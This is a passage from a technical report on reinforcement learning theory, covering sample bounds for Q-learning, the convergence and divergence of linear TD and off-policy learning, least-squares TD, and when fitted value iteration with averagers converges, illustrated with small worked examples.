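*Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning* (Boveiri and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2024) combines this idea with a second way of reducing variance. The method also attains the minimax bound, and its guarantee for policy evaluation adapts to the difficulty of the particular problem.

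Variance-reduced Q-learning stores three tables of |S||A| numbers, far fewer than the |S|²|A| probabilities of a full model. However, its sample bound of H³/ε² holds only for errors ε of up to 1, while planning in an estimated model is optimal for errors of up to H. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question whether any method that stores no model can be optimal over the whole range and still use less memory.

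### Learning from one trajectory

On a single trajectory, the behaviour policy and the process determine how often each pair receives an update. Let μ be the long-run fraction of steps that the trajectory spends on the least-visited pair. Peng considers Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy under which every pair can lead to every other, and proves that a suitable constant step size brings every error below ε, for ε up to 1, after about

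H⁴/(με²) + h

transitions, where h is a hitting time explained below.

The first term is the bound for a generative model, adjusted for uneven visits. The least-visited state-action pair receives one update every 1/μ steps on average, and 1/μ is |S||A| when all pairs are visited equally often. In the earlier version of the two-state example, state 2 leads back to state 1 with probability 1/10. If the behaviour policy chooses safe and risk equally often, the learner spends a seventh of its time on each, so 1/μ is 7. If the policy chooses safe on only 1% of visits to state 1, 1/μ rises to 595. The learner then needs 85 times as many transitions according to the first term, although it still spends a sixth of its time in state 1.

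The second term, h, is the largest expected number of steps from one pair to another when the trajectory runs backwards. It appears because the proof traces each entry back through the trajectory to find how much it still depends on the initial table, much as Watkins and Dayan's game searches down a deck of cards. Here Peng compares Q-learning with a simpler process that evaluates one fixed optimal policy. When the trace meets an earlier update of the entry it is following, it moves to the successor's entry with probability αγ, ends with probability α(1−γ), and otherwise keeps following the same entry. The probability that it reaches the start of the trajectory equals the weight remaining on the initial values.

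Peng shows that the trace lasts at most 4(H/(αμ) + h) steps on average. With a step size of order ε²/H³, the first term is of order H⁴/(με²). The second term, the waiting time h, does not grow with the horizon. An earlier bound by Li and colleagues had H × t_mix/μ in place of h. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which the starting point has little influence on where the trajectory is.

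A hitting time can be much shorter than a mixing time. In Peng's example, each of two states has two identical actions, and the behaviour policy picks between them at random. The process stays in the same state with a small probability p and otherwise switches. As p goes to zero, the mixing time grows like 1/p, because an observer who knows the starting state can predict the current one for a long time. At p = 0 the states alternate, and the chain never mixes.

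This barely affects hitting times. Suppose p = 0 and the target is a particular action in state 1. From state 2, the next step leads to state 1 and picks the target action half the time, so the expected time x satisfies x = 1 + (1 + x)/2, which gives x = 3. Starting from the wrong action in state 1 takes one more step, so the maximum expected time is 4, and it stays at 4 for every p up to 1/4.

### Choosing the step size from counts

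The step size in Peng's theorem depends on ε and, through a logarithm, on μ, which a learner usually doesn't know. Peng therefore adds a calibration rule for a fixed budget of 2n transitions:

1. During the first n transitions, only count the visits to each pair. Let M be the smallest count.
2. Set the step size to 2^18 × Hℓ/M or to 1/H, whichever is smaller, where ℓ is a logarithm of the table size, the horizon and the budget.
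3. Start from a table of zeros and run ordinary Q-learning with this step size on the remaining n transitions.

The least-visited pair will receive roughly M updates in the second half, and the effect of its initial value takes about H/α updates to fade. The rule makes α just large enough for the effect to fade within those M updates, with a safety margin, because a larger step would leave more noise. The rule attains the same rate as the theorem without requiring the values of ε or μ.

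The rule's safety margin is very large, though. With three pairs and γ = 0.9, the step size stays at 1/H = 0.1 until every pair has been visited more than a billion times. The rule shows that a learner can find a good step size from visit counts alone, but a practical version would need a much smaller constant.

Both terms of the bound have matching lower bounds, within limits. If the trajectory has never visited some state-action pair, that pair's entry is still zero, whatever the step sizes. Peng constructs MDPs in which every pair has value H and the probability of missing some pair in T steps is at least e^(−8T/h).

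The lower bound for the H⁴ term extends Li and colleagues' result to a constant step size chosen using data from an earlier part of the trajectory. It applies only when the trajectory has more than about H⁷/μ steps (10¹⁴/μ at γ = 0.99). It does not rule out a better rate for step sizes that adapt throughout learning.

### What happens as the discount factor approaches one

All these bounds grow without limit as γ approaches one, but the decision problem still makes sense without discounting, because an agent can maximize its average reward per step. In the original two-state example, V*(2) = 2/(1−γ) goes to infinity, while the difference V*(2) − V*(1) = 4/(2−γ) rises only from 3.64 at γ = 0.9 to 4. A learner can therefore estimate the average reward, which is 2, and the relative values of the states. The span, which is the gap between the largest and smallest relative values, replaces the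 horizon in many bounds. With a simulator, the minimax number of samples is |S||A| × span/ε², where ε is now the loss in reward per step.

Q-learning is harder to analyse in this setting because the backup no longer contracts. If two tables differ by the same constant in every entry, their backups differ by that constant too, so the gap doesn't shrink. Three results from 2026 deal with this in different ways.

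Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, keep the discount and adjust it on a schedule together with the step size. A discounted value multiplied by 1−γ differs from the average reward by at most (1−γ) × span, so in the two-state example an accuracy of 0.01 requires γ of about 0.9975. With suitable schedules, otherwise ordinary Q-learning estimates the best average reward from about |S||A| × span³/ε³ samples and finds a near-optimal policy from about |S||A| × span⁵/ε⁵. If several agents combine their tables from time to time, each agent needs proportionally fewer samples.

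*Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores a contraction by changing the process. Its "lazy" Q-learning treats each action as if it left the state unchanged with probability 1/2, which preserves the optimal policies and removes strict alternation between states. If some reference state is reachable from every state under every deterministic policy, the lazy backup contracts in a specially built measure of spread, and the number of samples grows only as 1/ε².

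However, the constants are very large. If K is the longest expected time to reach the reference state, the bound contains the factor 2^(6K) with a simulator and up to 2^(8K) on a trajectory. The version of the two-state example with returns to state 1 has K = 10, so even the smaller factor is about 10^18. In the paper's simulations on a four-state problem, the error fell at the predicted rate and the method did slightly better than ordinary Q-learning when it mixed the old and new states inside the target instead of simulating the pauses.

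*O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that subtracts a reference quantity, such as one fixed entry of the table, from every target. This stops all the values from drifting upwards together. The proof needs only that a table which changes little under a backup is close to some exact solution, not that the backup is a contraction. The paper proves this property for weakly communicating MDPs, in which every state can be reached from every other under some policy, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

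After n rounds with suitable step sizes, the expected loss of the greedy policy is of order 1/n, so a loss of ε takes about 1/ε rounds. This is consistent with the minimax bound of 1/ε² because the constant in the 1/n rate depends on the gap between the best policy and the next best. A deterministic policy is either optimal or loses at least this gap in some state, so the greedy policy is optimal once the error is small relative to the gap.

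This constant is also far too large to be useful in practice. In the two-state example with returns and rewards scaled to at most 1, the gap is 1/3, and the theorem requires a first step size of about 10^(−20). Kar and colleagues show that even with a much larger first step, the mean squared error in the backups falls as 1/n, so the error falls as about 1/√n, but possibly only after a long initial phase.

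## When does policy evaluation converge with a linear value function?

The sample bounds for tables grow with the number of state-action pairs, so they are of no use for a problem with 10^18 states. A linear value function stores a short list of weights instead. Each state s has d numerical features φ₁(s), …, φ_d(s), such as the stock level in an inventory problem or the number of pieces each player has left in a board game. The estimated value is a weighted sum of them,

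V_θ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θ_dφ_d(s),

and the learner adjusts only the weights θ. A table is the special case with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else.

The policy π stays fixed throughout, so the backup T^π contains no maximum over actions. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, linear TD(0) computes the same temporal difference as the tabular version, δ = r + γV_θ(s′) − V_θ(s), and then changes every weight in proportion to its feature:

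θ ← θ + α δ φ(s).

This is a gradient step on the squared gap between V_θ(s) and its target, with the target treated as fixed. Because the target also depends on θ, each step reduces a slightly different error from the one before. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) point out in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that the method is therefore not true steepest descent, and its convergence needs a separate proof.

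### The equation that the limit solves

Suppose the data contain state s with long-run frequency μ(s). Averaged over successors and states, the update direction is

Σ μ(s) φ(s) [ (T^π V_θ)(s) − V_θ(s) ],

with the sum over all states. TD(0) can settle only where this average is zero, which means that the gap between V_θ and its backup has zero weighted correlation with every feature. The same condition identifies the best weighted least-squares fit to the backup. If Π denotes the operation of replacing a function by its best fit (the projection), the limit must satisfy

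V_θ = Π T^π V_θ.

This is the projected Bellman equation. The average direction is linear in θ and equals b − Aθ, where the vector b is the average of φ(s) times the reward and the d × d matrix A is the average of φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ. Solving the projected equation therefore means solving Aθ = b.

This calculation uses the version of the two-state example in which state 2 can lead back to state 1. The policy always plays risk and spends one-sixth of its time in state 1. Its true values are 14.06 in state 1 and 17.19 in state 2. The only feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so a single weight θ gives the states values of θ and 2θ.

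- From state 1, the average successor value is 1.5θ, so the average update direction is 0.9 × 1.5θ − θ = 0.35θ.
- From state 2, the average successor value is 1.9θ. The temporal difference averages 2 + 1.71θ − 2θ, and multiplying by the feature gives 4 − 0.58θ.

Weighting these by 1/6 and 5/6 gives 3.33 − 0.425θ. So A = 0.425, b = 3.33 and the solution is θ = 7.84, which gives the states values of 7.84 and 15.69. The best fit to the true values under the same weights gives 8.85 and 17.71. So even with unlimited data, TD(0) approaches a different solution from the best fit.

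### Why on-policy data guarantee convergence

The contraction proof for tables measured errors by the maximum norm, but a least-squares fit can increase the largest error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used a norm that suits the fit instead. Let μ be the stationary distribution of the policy, meaning the long-run fraction of time that it spends in each state, and define

‖V‖² = Σ μ(s) V(s)².

Averaging over successors does not increase this norm. Let P be the policy's transition matrix, so that (PV)(s) is the average of V over the successors of s. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

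‖PV‖² ≤ Σ_s μ(s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s) V(s′)².

The total weight on V(s′)² on the right-hand side is Σ_s μ(s)P(s′|s), the probability of being in s′ one step after a state drawn from μ. Because μ is stationary, this probability is μ(s′), so the right-hand side equals ‖V‖². The backups of two functions V and W differ by γP(V − W), so applying T^π multiplies the distance between them by at most γ.

Projection does not increase the norm either. The residual V − ΠV is orthogonal to every function the features can represent, so Pythagoras's theorem gives ‖V‖² = ‖ΠV‖² + ‖V − ΠV‖², and hence ‖ΠV‖ ≤ ‖V‖. The combined map ΠT^π is therefore a contraction with factor γ and has exactly one fixed point.

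TD(0) takes small steps instead of applying ΠT^π in full, so one more argument is necessary. Let θ* solve the projected equation, and let e = V_θ − V_θ* be the error in the values. The average direction is zero at θ*, and subtracting it shows that the inner product of θ − θ* with the average update is

Σ μ(s) e(s) [ γ(Pe)(s) − e(s) ] ≤ γ‖e‖·‖Pe‖ − ‖e‖² ≤ −(1−γ)‖e‖².

The right-hand side is negative whenever e is non-zero, so the average update points towards θ*. Step sizes that shrink over time average out the noise, as they do for a tabular value function.

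Tsitsiklis and Van Roy state the resulting theorem for a single endless trajectory in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, the conference version of their work. The weights converge to θ* with probability one if every state can be reached from every other, state visits don't follow a fixed cycle, no feature is a linear combination of the others, and the step sizes are chosen in advance, never increase and satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. The algorithm doesn't need μ as an input, because following the policy visits states with the right frequencies. The journal version also covers infinitely many states, and was the first convergence proof of this kind for functions with fewer weights than states.

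The inequality above also makes linear TD easier to handle than Q-learning in Zhang's computer-checked proof. Ordinary squared distance already decreases on average, so the linear TD argument does not need the high p-norms that Q-learning requires.

### How far the limit is from the best fit

The fixed point V̂ = V_θ* lies within a known multiple of the smallest error that the features allow. Since V^π is its own backup, ΠV^π = ΠT^πV^π, and the contraction gives

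‖V̂ − ΠV^π‖ ≤ γ‖V̂ − V^π‖.

The triangle inequality then yields the bound in the 1997 paper, ‖V̂ − V^π‖ ≤ ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖/(1−γ). Pythagoras's theorem gives a sharper result, because V̂ − ΠV^π lies in the space of representable functions and ΠV^π − V^π is orthogonal to it:

‖V̂ − V^π‖² = ‖V̂ − ΠV^π‖² + ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖² ≤ γ²‖V̂ − V^π‖² + ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖².

Rearranging gives

‖V̂ − V^π‖ ≤ ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖/√(1−γ²).

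At γ = 0.9 the factor is 2.3 instead of 10, and at γ = 0.99 it is 7.1 instead of 100. In the example, the weighted root-mean-square error is 2.18 for the best fit and 2.89 for the TD solution, a ratio of 1.32. If the features can represent V^π exactly, the best-fit error is zero and TD(0) converges to V^π.

TD(λ), which averages targets over several steps, reduces the gap. With features, it keeps a decaying sum of recent feature vectors and moves the weights along that sum after each temporal difference. The same proof applies with γ replaced by the smaller contraction factor from the tabular case, γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ).

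| λ, at γ = 0.9 | Contraction factor | Original error factor | Error factor by Pythagoras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 5.5 | 1.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.8 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 1 the method no longer bootstraps, and it converges to the best linear fit to the value function. Larger values of λ make the targets noisier, however, because they include more random rewards. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that smaller values of λ had often led to much faster convergence in experiments, and that nobody fully understood why.

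### When the states come from another distribution

In the proof, the transition matrix doesn't expand distances weighted by μ because μ is the policy's stationary distribution, and the projection doesn't expand them because the fit is also weighted by μ. If the seed states come from a different distribution ρ, the fit minimises the error weighted by ρ, and this projection can expand distances weighted by μ.

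Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a very small example. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, all rewards are zero and γ = 0.99. The feature is again 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so θ = 0 represents the true values exactly. Suppose 99% of the updates start in state 1. Then

A = 0.99 × 1 × (1 − 1.98) + 0.01 × 2 × (2 − 1.98) = −0.97.

The average update is −Aθ = 0.97θ, which pushes any non-zero weight further from zero. At a constant step size of 0.1, the weight grows about tenfold every 25 updates.

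An update in state 1 raises the estimate θ toward the target 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ. That also raises the value of state 2, which makes the next target larger. An update in state 2 lowers θ, because its target is 1.98θ and its estimate is 2θ, but these corrections are small and rare. If the learner follows the process, it soon reaches state 2 and stays there. All the stationary weight is on state 2, so A is 2 × (2 − 1.98) = +0.04, and θ shrinks to zero. θ grows whenever more than about 4% of the data comes from state 1.

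Backing up the values θ and 2θ gives 1.98θ in both states, which slightly reduces the value of state 2. The projection then fits a multiple of (1, 2) to these backed-up values. Because nearly all the weight is on state 1, the fit gives about 1.94θ in state 1 and therefore 3.88θ in state 2, almost double the backed-up value.

Before 1997, the literature contained both convergence proofs and examples of divergence for linear TD. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy reconciled them by observing, as Richard Sutton had suggested, that the divergent examples all sampled states with frequencies unrelated to how often the process visits them. They also proved a converse: for any sampling distribution other than the stationary one, there is a Markov chain with that stationary distribution and a set of features for which TD(0) diverges. Sampling from a distribution close to the stationary one therefore doesn't guarantee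 convergence in general, although it may be good enough for a particular problem.

### Learning about one policy from another's data

Off-policy learning naturally produces the wrong state distribution, because the data come from a behaviour policy rather than the policy being evaluated. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* distinguish two difficulties. The one they call easy is making the targets reflect the evaluated policy. The learner can do this by multiplying each update by the probability of the observed action under the evaluated policy, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. This corrects the average target in each state, but the second difficulty remains, because the frequencies of the states do not change.

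In the two-state example with returns, suppose the learner evaluates "always risk" using data from a policy that sometimes plays safe in state 1. The learner gives zero weight to transitions that follow safe and scales up the weight of those that follow risk. The updates in each state are then correct on average, but the behaviour policy stays in state 1 longer than "always risk" would.

| Chance of safe in the data | Time in state 1 | A | Solution for states 1 and 2 | TD(0) |
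|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.425 | 7.8 and 15.7 | converges |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.314 | 9.1 and 18.2 | converges |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.115 | 17.4 and 34.8 | converges |
| 0.85 | 57% | 0.049 | 35.3 and 70.6 | converges |
| 0.9 | 67% | −0.040 | −33.3 and −66.7 | diverges |

The true values remain 14.1 and 17.2 in every row. TD(0) diverges once the behaviour policy plays safe more than about 88% of the time. Just below that threshold it still converges, but to impossible values, since no policy in this example can earn more than 20. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence that off-policy values are accurate.

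### Baird's counterexample

Leemon Baird published the best-known example of divergence in 1995. Five outer states each lead to a sixth state, which leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. Seven weights define the values:

- V(s) = w₀ + 2w_s for each outer state s = 1, …, 5;
- V(6) = 2w₀ + w₆.

TD(0) updates all six states equally often. Suppose V(6) starts well above the other values. Each outer state's target, γV(6), then exceeds its estimate, so its update raises the shared weight w₀. The update in state 6 lowers w₀, but only in proportion to the small gap (1−γ)V(6). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the result as five upward pushes for every downward one. Raising w₀ also raises V(6) and therefore the outer states' targets. With a discount factor close to 1, the weights grow without limit. Under on-policy sampling, nearly all the updates would take place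 in state 6, and they would pull w₀ back down.

The growth comes from making small changes to a shared weight in the wrong proportions, not from a lack of flexibility in the function. The seven weights can represent any six values, including the correct ones, so the projection changes nothing, and a backup followed by an exact fit would be ordinary value iteration, which converges. The stability of off-policy TD(0) therefore depends on the matrix A, not on whether ΠT^π is a contraction, because the average update shrinks errors in the values only if the relevant eigenvalues of A have positive real parts.

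The survey also distinguishes this failure from overfitting, in which a function matches noise in a small sample. More data fixes overfitting, but a divergent method continues to diverge as more data leads to more updates.

### The deadly triad

The "deadly triad" is the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. According to the lecture slides, any two of these are safe together, but all three may make the weights grow to infinity. For linear policy evaluation, the results so far explain why removing any one of them is enough to prevent this divergence.

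With a table, an update in one state doesn't change the other entries, so TD(0) converges for any visiting frequencies that stay positive. With λ = 1, there is no bootstrapping, so the targets don't depend on θ. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that the method is then true steepest descent on a fixed squared error, and with suitable step sizes it converges to the best fit under the state weights in the data, whatever they are. With on-policy data, the contraction proof applies.

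The triad does not always cause divergence. Four of the five cases in the table above converge, three of them with off-policy data. Kang's example cannot diverge under any sampling distribution if γ is below 1/2, because the target for state 1 is then smaller than the state's current estimate. Even Baird's example diverges only if γ is above 14/15 (about 0.93). At γ = 0.9, averaging the updates over the six states shows that the values return to zero.

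An off-policy method's success on one problem is therefore little evidence that it will work on the next, where a longer horizon or a different behaviour policy may change the sign of an eigenvalue. Gradient-corrected TD changes the update so that it converges for every behaviour policy.

### Solving the equation directly

Since the limit of TD(0) solves Aθ = b, a learner can estimate A and b and solve the system. This is least-squares TD. From n transitions it computes

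Â = (1/n) Σ φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ and b̂ = (1/n) Σ φ(s) r,

and returns the θ that satisfies Âθ = b̂. For off-policy data, each term carries the same correction for the action as before.

Least-squares TD needs no step size or initial weights, and it uses every stored transition at once. It cannot diverge in the way TD(0) does, because it does not iterate. In Kang's example it returns θ = 0 immediately, whether A is +0.04 or −0.97. However, it needs more computation and memory than TD(0). TD(0) needs time and memory proportional to d per transition, while least-squares TD stores a d × d matrix and needs on the order of d² operations to update it, or d³ to solve the system from scratch. With 1,000 features the matrix has a million entries, which is manageable, but with a million features it has 10^12.

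*Weighted Bellman Equations and their Applications in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Yu and Bertsekas, 2012) studies the projected equation for arbitrary state weights. Some weights may be zero, as long as the values at the sampled states determine the fit everywhere. The only other requirement is that the equation has a unique solution. If the features can represent V^π, that solution is V^π, whatever the weights.

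Otherwise the solution can be poor. Following Scherrer, Yu and Bertsekas describe it as an oblique projection of V^π. An ordinary projection is perpendicular to the space of representable functions, but the angle of this one depends on the state weights and the transition probabilities. If the angle is shallow, the solution is far from V^π. Their error bound multiplies the best-fit error by a factor that depends on the features, the weights and the process, and that factor has no upper limit such as 1/√(1−γ²).

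In the two-state example, least-squares TD would find the solution in every row of the earlier table, including the last, where it would assign negative values to a process that never produces a negative reward. It is also very sensitive to noise near the threshold. If the estimate of A is too high by 0.05, the on-policy estimate of θ falls only from 7.8 to 7.0, but in the fourth row, where A is 0.049, the same error halves the estimate of θ. An error of −0.05 there reverses its sign. Least-squares TD removes the instability of the iteration, but it keeps the bias of the equation and can amplify sampling error when A is nearly singular.

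### Features that depend on one another

The 1997 theorem and Zhang's formal proof both require linearly independent features. Practical feature sets often violate this condition, for instance when one sensor reading duplicates another, and a learner that receives its data over time cannot check it in advance. Suppose the feature (1, 2) in the on-policy example appears twice, with weights θ₁ and θ₂. Only their sum affects the values, so every pair with θ₁ + θ₂ = 7.84 solves the projected equation. Both weights receive identical updates, so their difference never changes, and the pair that TD(0) approaches depends on the initial weights.

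*Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) gave the first convergence rates that need no assumption about the features and no change to the algorithm. Earlier work had shown that the weights still approach the set of solutions, but not how fast. Xie and colleagues measure the squared distance from θ to the nearest solution instead of to a fixed point. All solutions give the same values, so the value function converges to a single limit even though the weights may not be uniquely determined.

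Their theorem covers TD(λ) on one on-policy trajectory with step sizes α/(t + t₀)^ξ, where ξ is above 1/2 and at most 1. If α and t₀ are large enough, the expected squared distance after t steps is of order

(ln t)/t^(2ξ−1).

With ξ = 1, the guaranteed rate for the squared distance is (ln t)/t, so the typical error in the values falls almost as fast as 1/√t, the rate for an average of independent samples. With ξ = 0.8, the guaranteed rate slows to about t^(−0.6).

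Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for undiscounted average reward, where it had been unclear whether the equation always has a solution when features are dependent. Adding a constant to every value makes no difference there, so they treat functions that differ only by a constant as equivalent.

The theorem gives the rate at which the error shrinks, but not the number of samples a given problem needs. The constants, and how large α and t₀ must be, depend on the features and on how quickly the starting state's influence on the trajectory fades. If α is too small, the error can shrink more slowly than the stated rate, much as Q-learning with steps of 1/t becomes extremely slow at long horizons.

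## Why can fitting the values after each backup make value iteration diverge?

Linear TD evaluates one fixed policy and moves its weights a small step after each transition. Fitted value iteration looks for the optimal values, so it uses the control backup T, and it refits the whole function in every round. Starting from some function V₀, it repeats three steps:

1. Choose seed states s₁, …, s_N.
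2. Compute the backup (TV_k)(s_i) at each seed state.
3. Fit a function to the N backed-up values and call it V_{k+1}.

The fitted function gives a value for every state, so the next round's backups can use the values of successors that are not seed states. Each round takes N backups and one fit, however many states the process has. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) analyses the version with sampled backups. Here the backups are exact and the seed states are the same in every round, so any divergence comes from the fit.

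If every fit came within ε of TV_k in every state, the earlier bound for slightly wrong backups would apply, and the values would end within ε/(1−γ) of V*. But the fitting error can grow along with the values, and then no fixed ε bounds it.

### A counterexample with two states

In *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1994) demonstrate this on the process that Kang used for off-policy TD. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself forever. No transition gives a reward, and a single feature gives the two states values of w and 2w, so w = 0 is exactly right. Lizotte's *Convergent Fitted Value Iteration with Linear Function Approximation* gives a version that terminates from state 2 with probability ε.

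The backed-up values are 2γw in state 1 and 2(1−ε)γw in state 2. With both states as seeds, least squares picks the new weight w′ that minimizes

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2(1−ε)γw)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 2γw + 4(1−ε)γw, so

w′ = (6−4ε)γ/5 × w.

With ε = 0 and γ = 0.9, each round multiplies the weight by 1.08, so any error doubles about every nine rounds. The iteration diverges whenever γ exceeds 5/(6−4ε), which equals 5/6 when the process never terminates (ε = 0). At γ = 0.9, the iteration converges if the termination probability ε is above 1/9.

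The method fails even though the seed states cover the whole process and the function class contains the true values. Munos and Szepesvári conclude that a function class has to be judged by how well it represents the backups of its own members. In the example, the backup of (w, 2w) is (2γw, 2γw), and its distance from the nearest representable function grows in proportion to w. The inherent Bellman error is the largest such distance, so it is infinite here.

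Larger control problems can fail in the same way. Lizotte describes a 21 × 21 grid, due to Boyan and Moore, in which each move earns a reward of −0.5 until the agent reaches one corner. With coordinates x and y between 0 and 1, the optimal value is exactly −20 + 10x + 10y, but fitted value iteration with linear regression on the coordinates diverges.

In the small example, TD(0) with equally many updates in both states also diverges when γ > 5/6. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) describes the traditional view that TD and full fitting differ only in the number of updates towards each target function: TD makes one, and full fitting corresponds to infinitely many.

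However, either method can fail where the other works. TD(0) diverges in Baird's counterexample, although an exact fit would give ordinary value iteration, which converges. The reverse happens if the feature of state 2 is changed to −2 and only state 1 is used as a seed. At γ = 0.9, a full fit then multiplies the weight by −1.8, so it overshoots further each time, while TD(0) with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the weight by 0.72 and converges.

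### A backup and a fit that shrink different distances

The backup contracts in the maximum norm. Least squares never increases Euclidean distance, with each state weighted by its share of the seeds. Both operations can therefore be safe in their own norm and still expand distances when combined. Starting from w = 1, one round of the counterexample at γ = 0.9 gives:

| | Values | Largest value | Euclidean length |
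|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| After the backup | (1.8, 1.8) | 1.80 | 2.55 |
| After the fit | (1.08, 2.16) | 2.16 | 2.41 |

The backup reduces the largest value, but it also copies state 2's value into state 1, which increases the Euclidean length of the value vector. The fit then reduces that length, but the feature forces state 2's value to be double state 1's, which increases the largest value. After both steps, both measures are 8% higher than at the start.

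On-policy evaluation avoids this conflict because the norm weighted by the stationary distribution suits both operations. In control, the greedy policy changes between rounds, so its stationary distribution changes too.

Value iteration can also diverge when the fit minimizes the maximum norm of the error. *Factored Value Iteration Converges* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) applies different fits to the values (1, 1) with the same feature. Least squares gives (0.6, 1.2). Minimizing the largest error gives (0.67, 1.33), which is worse, and the resulting iteration diverges for any γ above 3/4. The nearest representable function in some norm can be larger in that norm than the function it approximates. The convergence proof requires a fit that never moves two sets of values further apart.

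### Averagers

Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved convergence for a wide class of fits with this property. In an averager, the fitted value of each state is a weighted average of the values at the seed states:

(MV)(s) = β₁(s)V(s₁) + … + β_N(s)V(s_N).

The weights are non-negative and add up to at most 1, and they depend on where the seed states are but not on their values. The definition also allows a fixed constant for each state, which cancels in the proof.

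Apply M to two functions V and W. At any state, the results differ by a weighted average of the differences V(s_i) − W(s_i), which cannot exceed the largest of them. So M is a non-expansion in the maximum norm, and

‖MTV − MTW‖ ≤ ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖.

The combined map, a backup followed by a fit, is a γ-contraction, so by Banach's theorem fitted value iteration converges to the same function from any starting point. The proof covers the maximum over actions and works for any choice of seed states, including one that no policy would produce.

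Gordon also observed that the approximate algorithm is an exact algorithm for a different environment. To see this, substitute the averages into a backup at seed state s_i. The value of seed state s_j then appears with total weight

Σ P(s′|s_i, a) β_j(s′),

summed over the successors s′. These weights are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so they are transition probabilities between seed states, with any remainder as a chance of termination. The new process takes an ordinary step and then jumps to a random seed state, chosen with probabilities β_j(s′). Fitted value iteration solves this smaller MDP exactly, and its error comes from the extra jump.

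Several common methods are averagers:

| Fit | Weight of a seed state in the value of s |
|---|---|
| State aggregation | A fixed share if it lies in the same cell as s, otherwise zero |
| k nearest neighbours | 1/k if it is one of the k seeds closest to s, otherwise zero |
| Kernel average | Its closeness to s, divided by the total closeness of all seeds |
| Linear interpolation | Set by the position of s between the surrounding grid points |

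A straight line through two seed states is an averager only between them. With seeds at positions 0 and 1, the value at 0.3 is 0.7V(0) + 0.3V(1). At position 2, the same line gives 2V(1) − V(0), so errors of +1 at the second seed and −1 at the first become an error of +3. In the counterexample, fitting the line at state 1 alone and extending it to state 2 doubles the backed-up value, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that the iteration then diverges for any γ above 1/2. Fitting at state 2 alone halves the value for state 1, and the iteration converges.

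### Rust's random grid

The economist John Rust proposed a related form of averaging in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (1997), for continuous states with a known transition density p. The method draws N seed states uniformly at random once and replaces the integral over successors with a weighted average over the seeds:

(T̂V)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ w_i V(s_i) ], where w_i = p(s_i|s, a) / Σ_j p(s_j|s, a).

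If an action has densities of 0.5, 1.5 and 1 at three seed states, the states' weights are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so T̂ is a γ-contraction for any draw in which they are defined. Value iteration runs on the N seeds alone, and the same formula then gives the value of any other state with no separate fit.

Dividing by the sum of the densities guarantees the contraction. An ordinary Monte Carlo estimate divides by N instead, so its weights sum to 1 only on average. In a particular draw they may sum to more than 1/γ, and the backup can then expand errors.

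The method works best when each action spreads its successor states widely. If an action confines them to a tenth of the range in each of six dimensions, only about one uniformly drawn seed in a million lands where the density is positive. If a few seeds land there, the backup still contracts, but it averages over very few values. Deterministic transitions have no density for the method to use.

### What averaging costs in accuracy

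Let V̂ be the limit of the iteration. Since V̂ = MTV̂ and V* = TV*, the contraction gives ‖V̂ − MV*‖ ≤ γ‖V̂ − V*‖. The triangle inequality then yields the bound that Szita and Lőrincz state for any fit that is a non-expansion in the maximum norm:

‖V̂ − V*‖ ≤ ‖MV* − V*‖/(1−γ).

The numerator is the error from fitting the true values once. State aggregation divides the states into cells and stores one value per cell. If V* varies by at most e within any cell, averaging it over the cell's seed states changes no value by more than e. The fitted values therefore lie within e/(1−γ) of V*, and the greedy policy loses at most 2γe/(1−γ)² by the earlier bound. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove these bounds for every choice of sampling weights within the cells.

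Suppose that both states of the report's original two-state example share a cell with equal weights. If the cell has value W, safe gives state 1 a backup of 1 + 0.9W and risk gives only 0.9W, because both states now have the same value and risk gains nothing by reaching state 2. The fitted value satisfies W = (1 + 2)/2 + 0.9W, so W = 15, which is below both true values, 16.36 and 20. A direct fit to the true values gave 18.18. Whatever the weights, the greedy policy chooses safe and loses 6.36 in value.

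The bounds are much larger here, at 36 for the values and 655 for the policy, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that they can be exact. Their example has four states in two cells, given here with rewards instead of costs and γ = 0.9:

- "End" gives no reward and never changes. "Toll" incurs a penalty of 1 and leads to End. They share a cell.
- "Bonus" gives a reward of 1 and leads to "Fork". At Fork, the agent can move to End without penalty or stay and incur a penalty of 18. These two states share the other cell.

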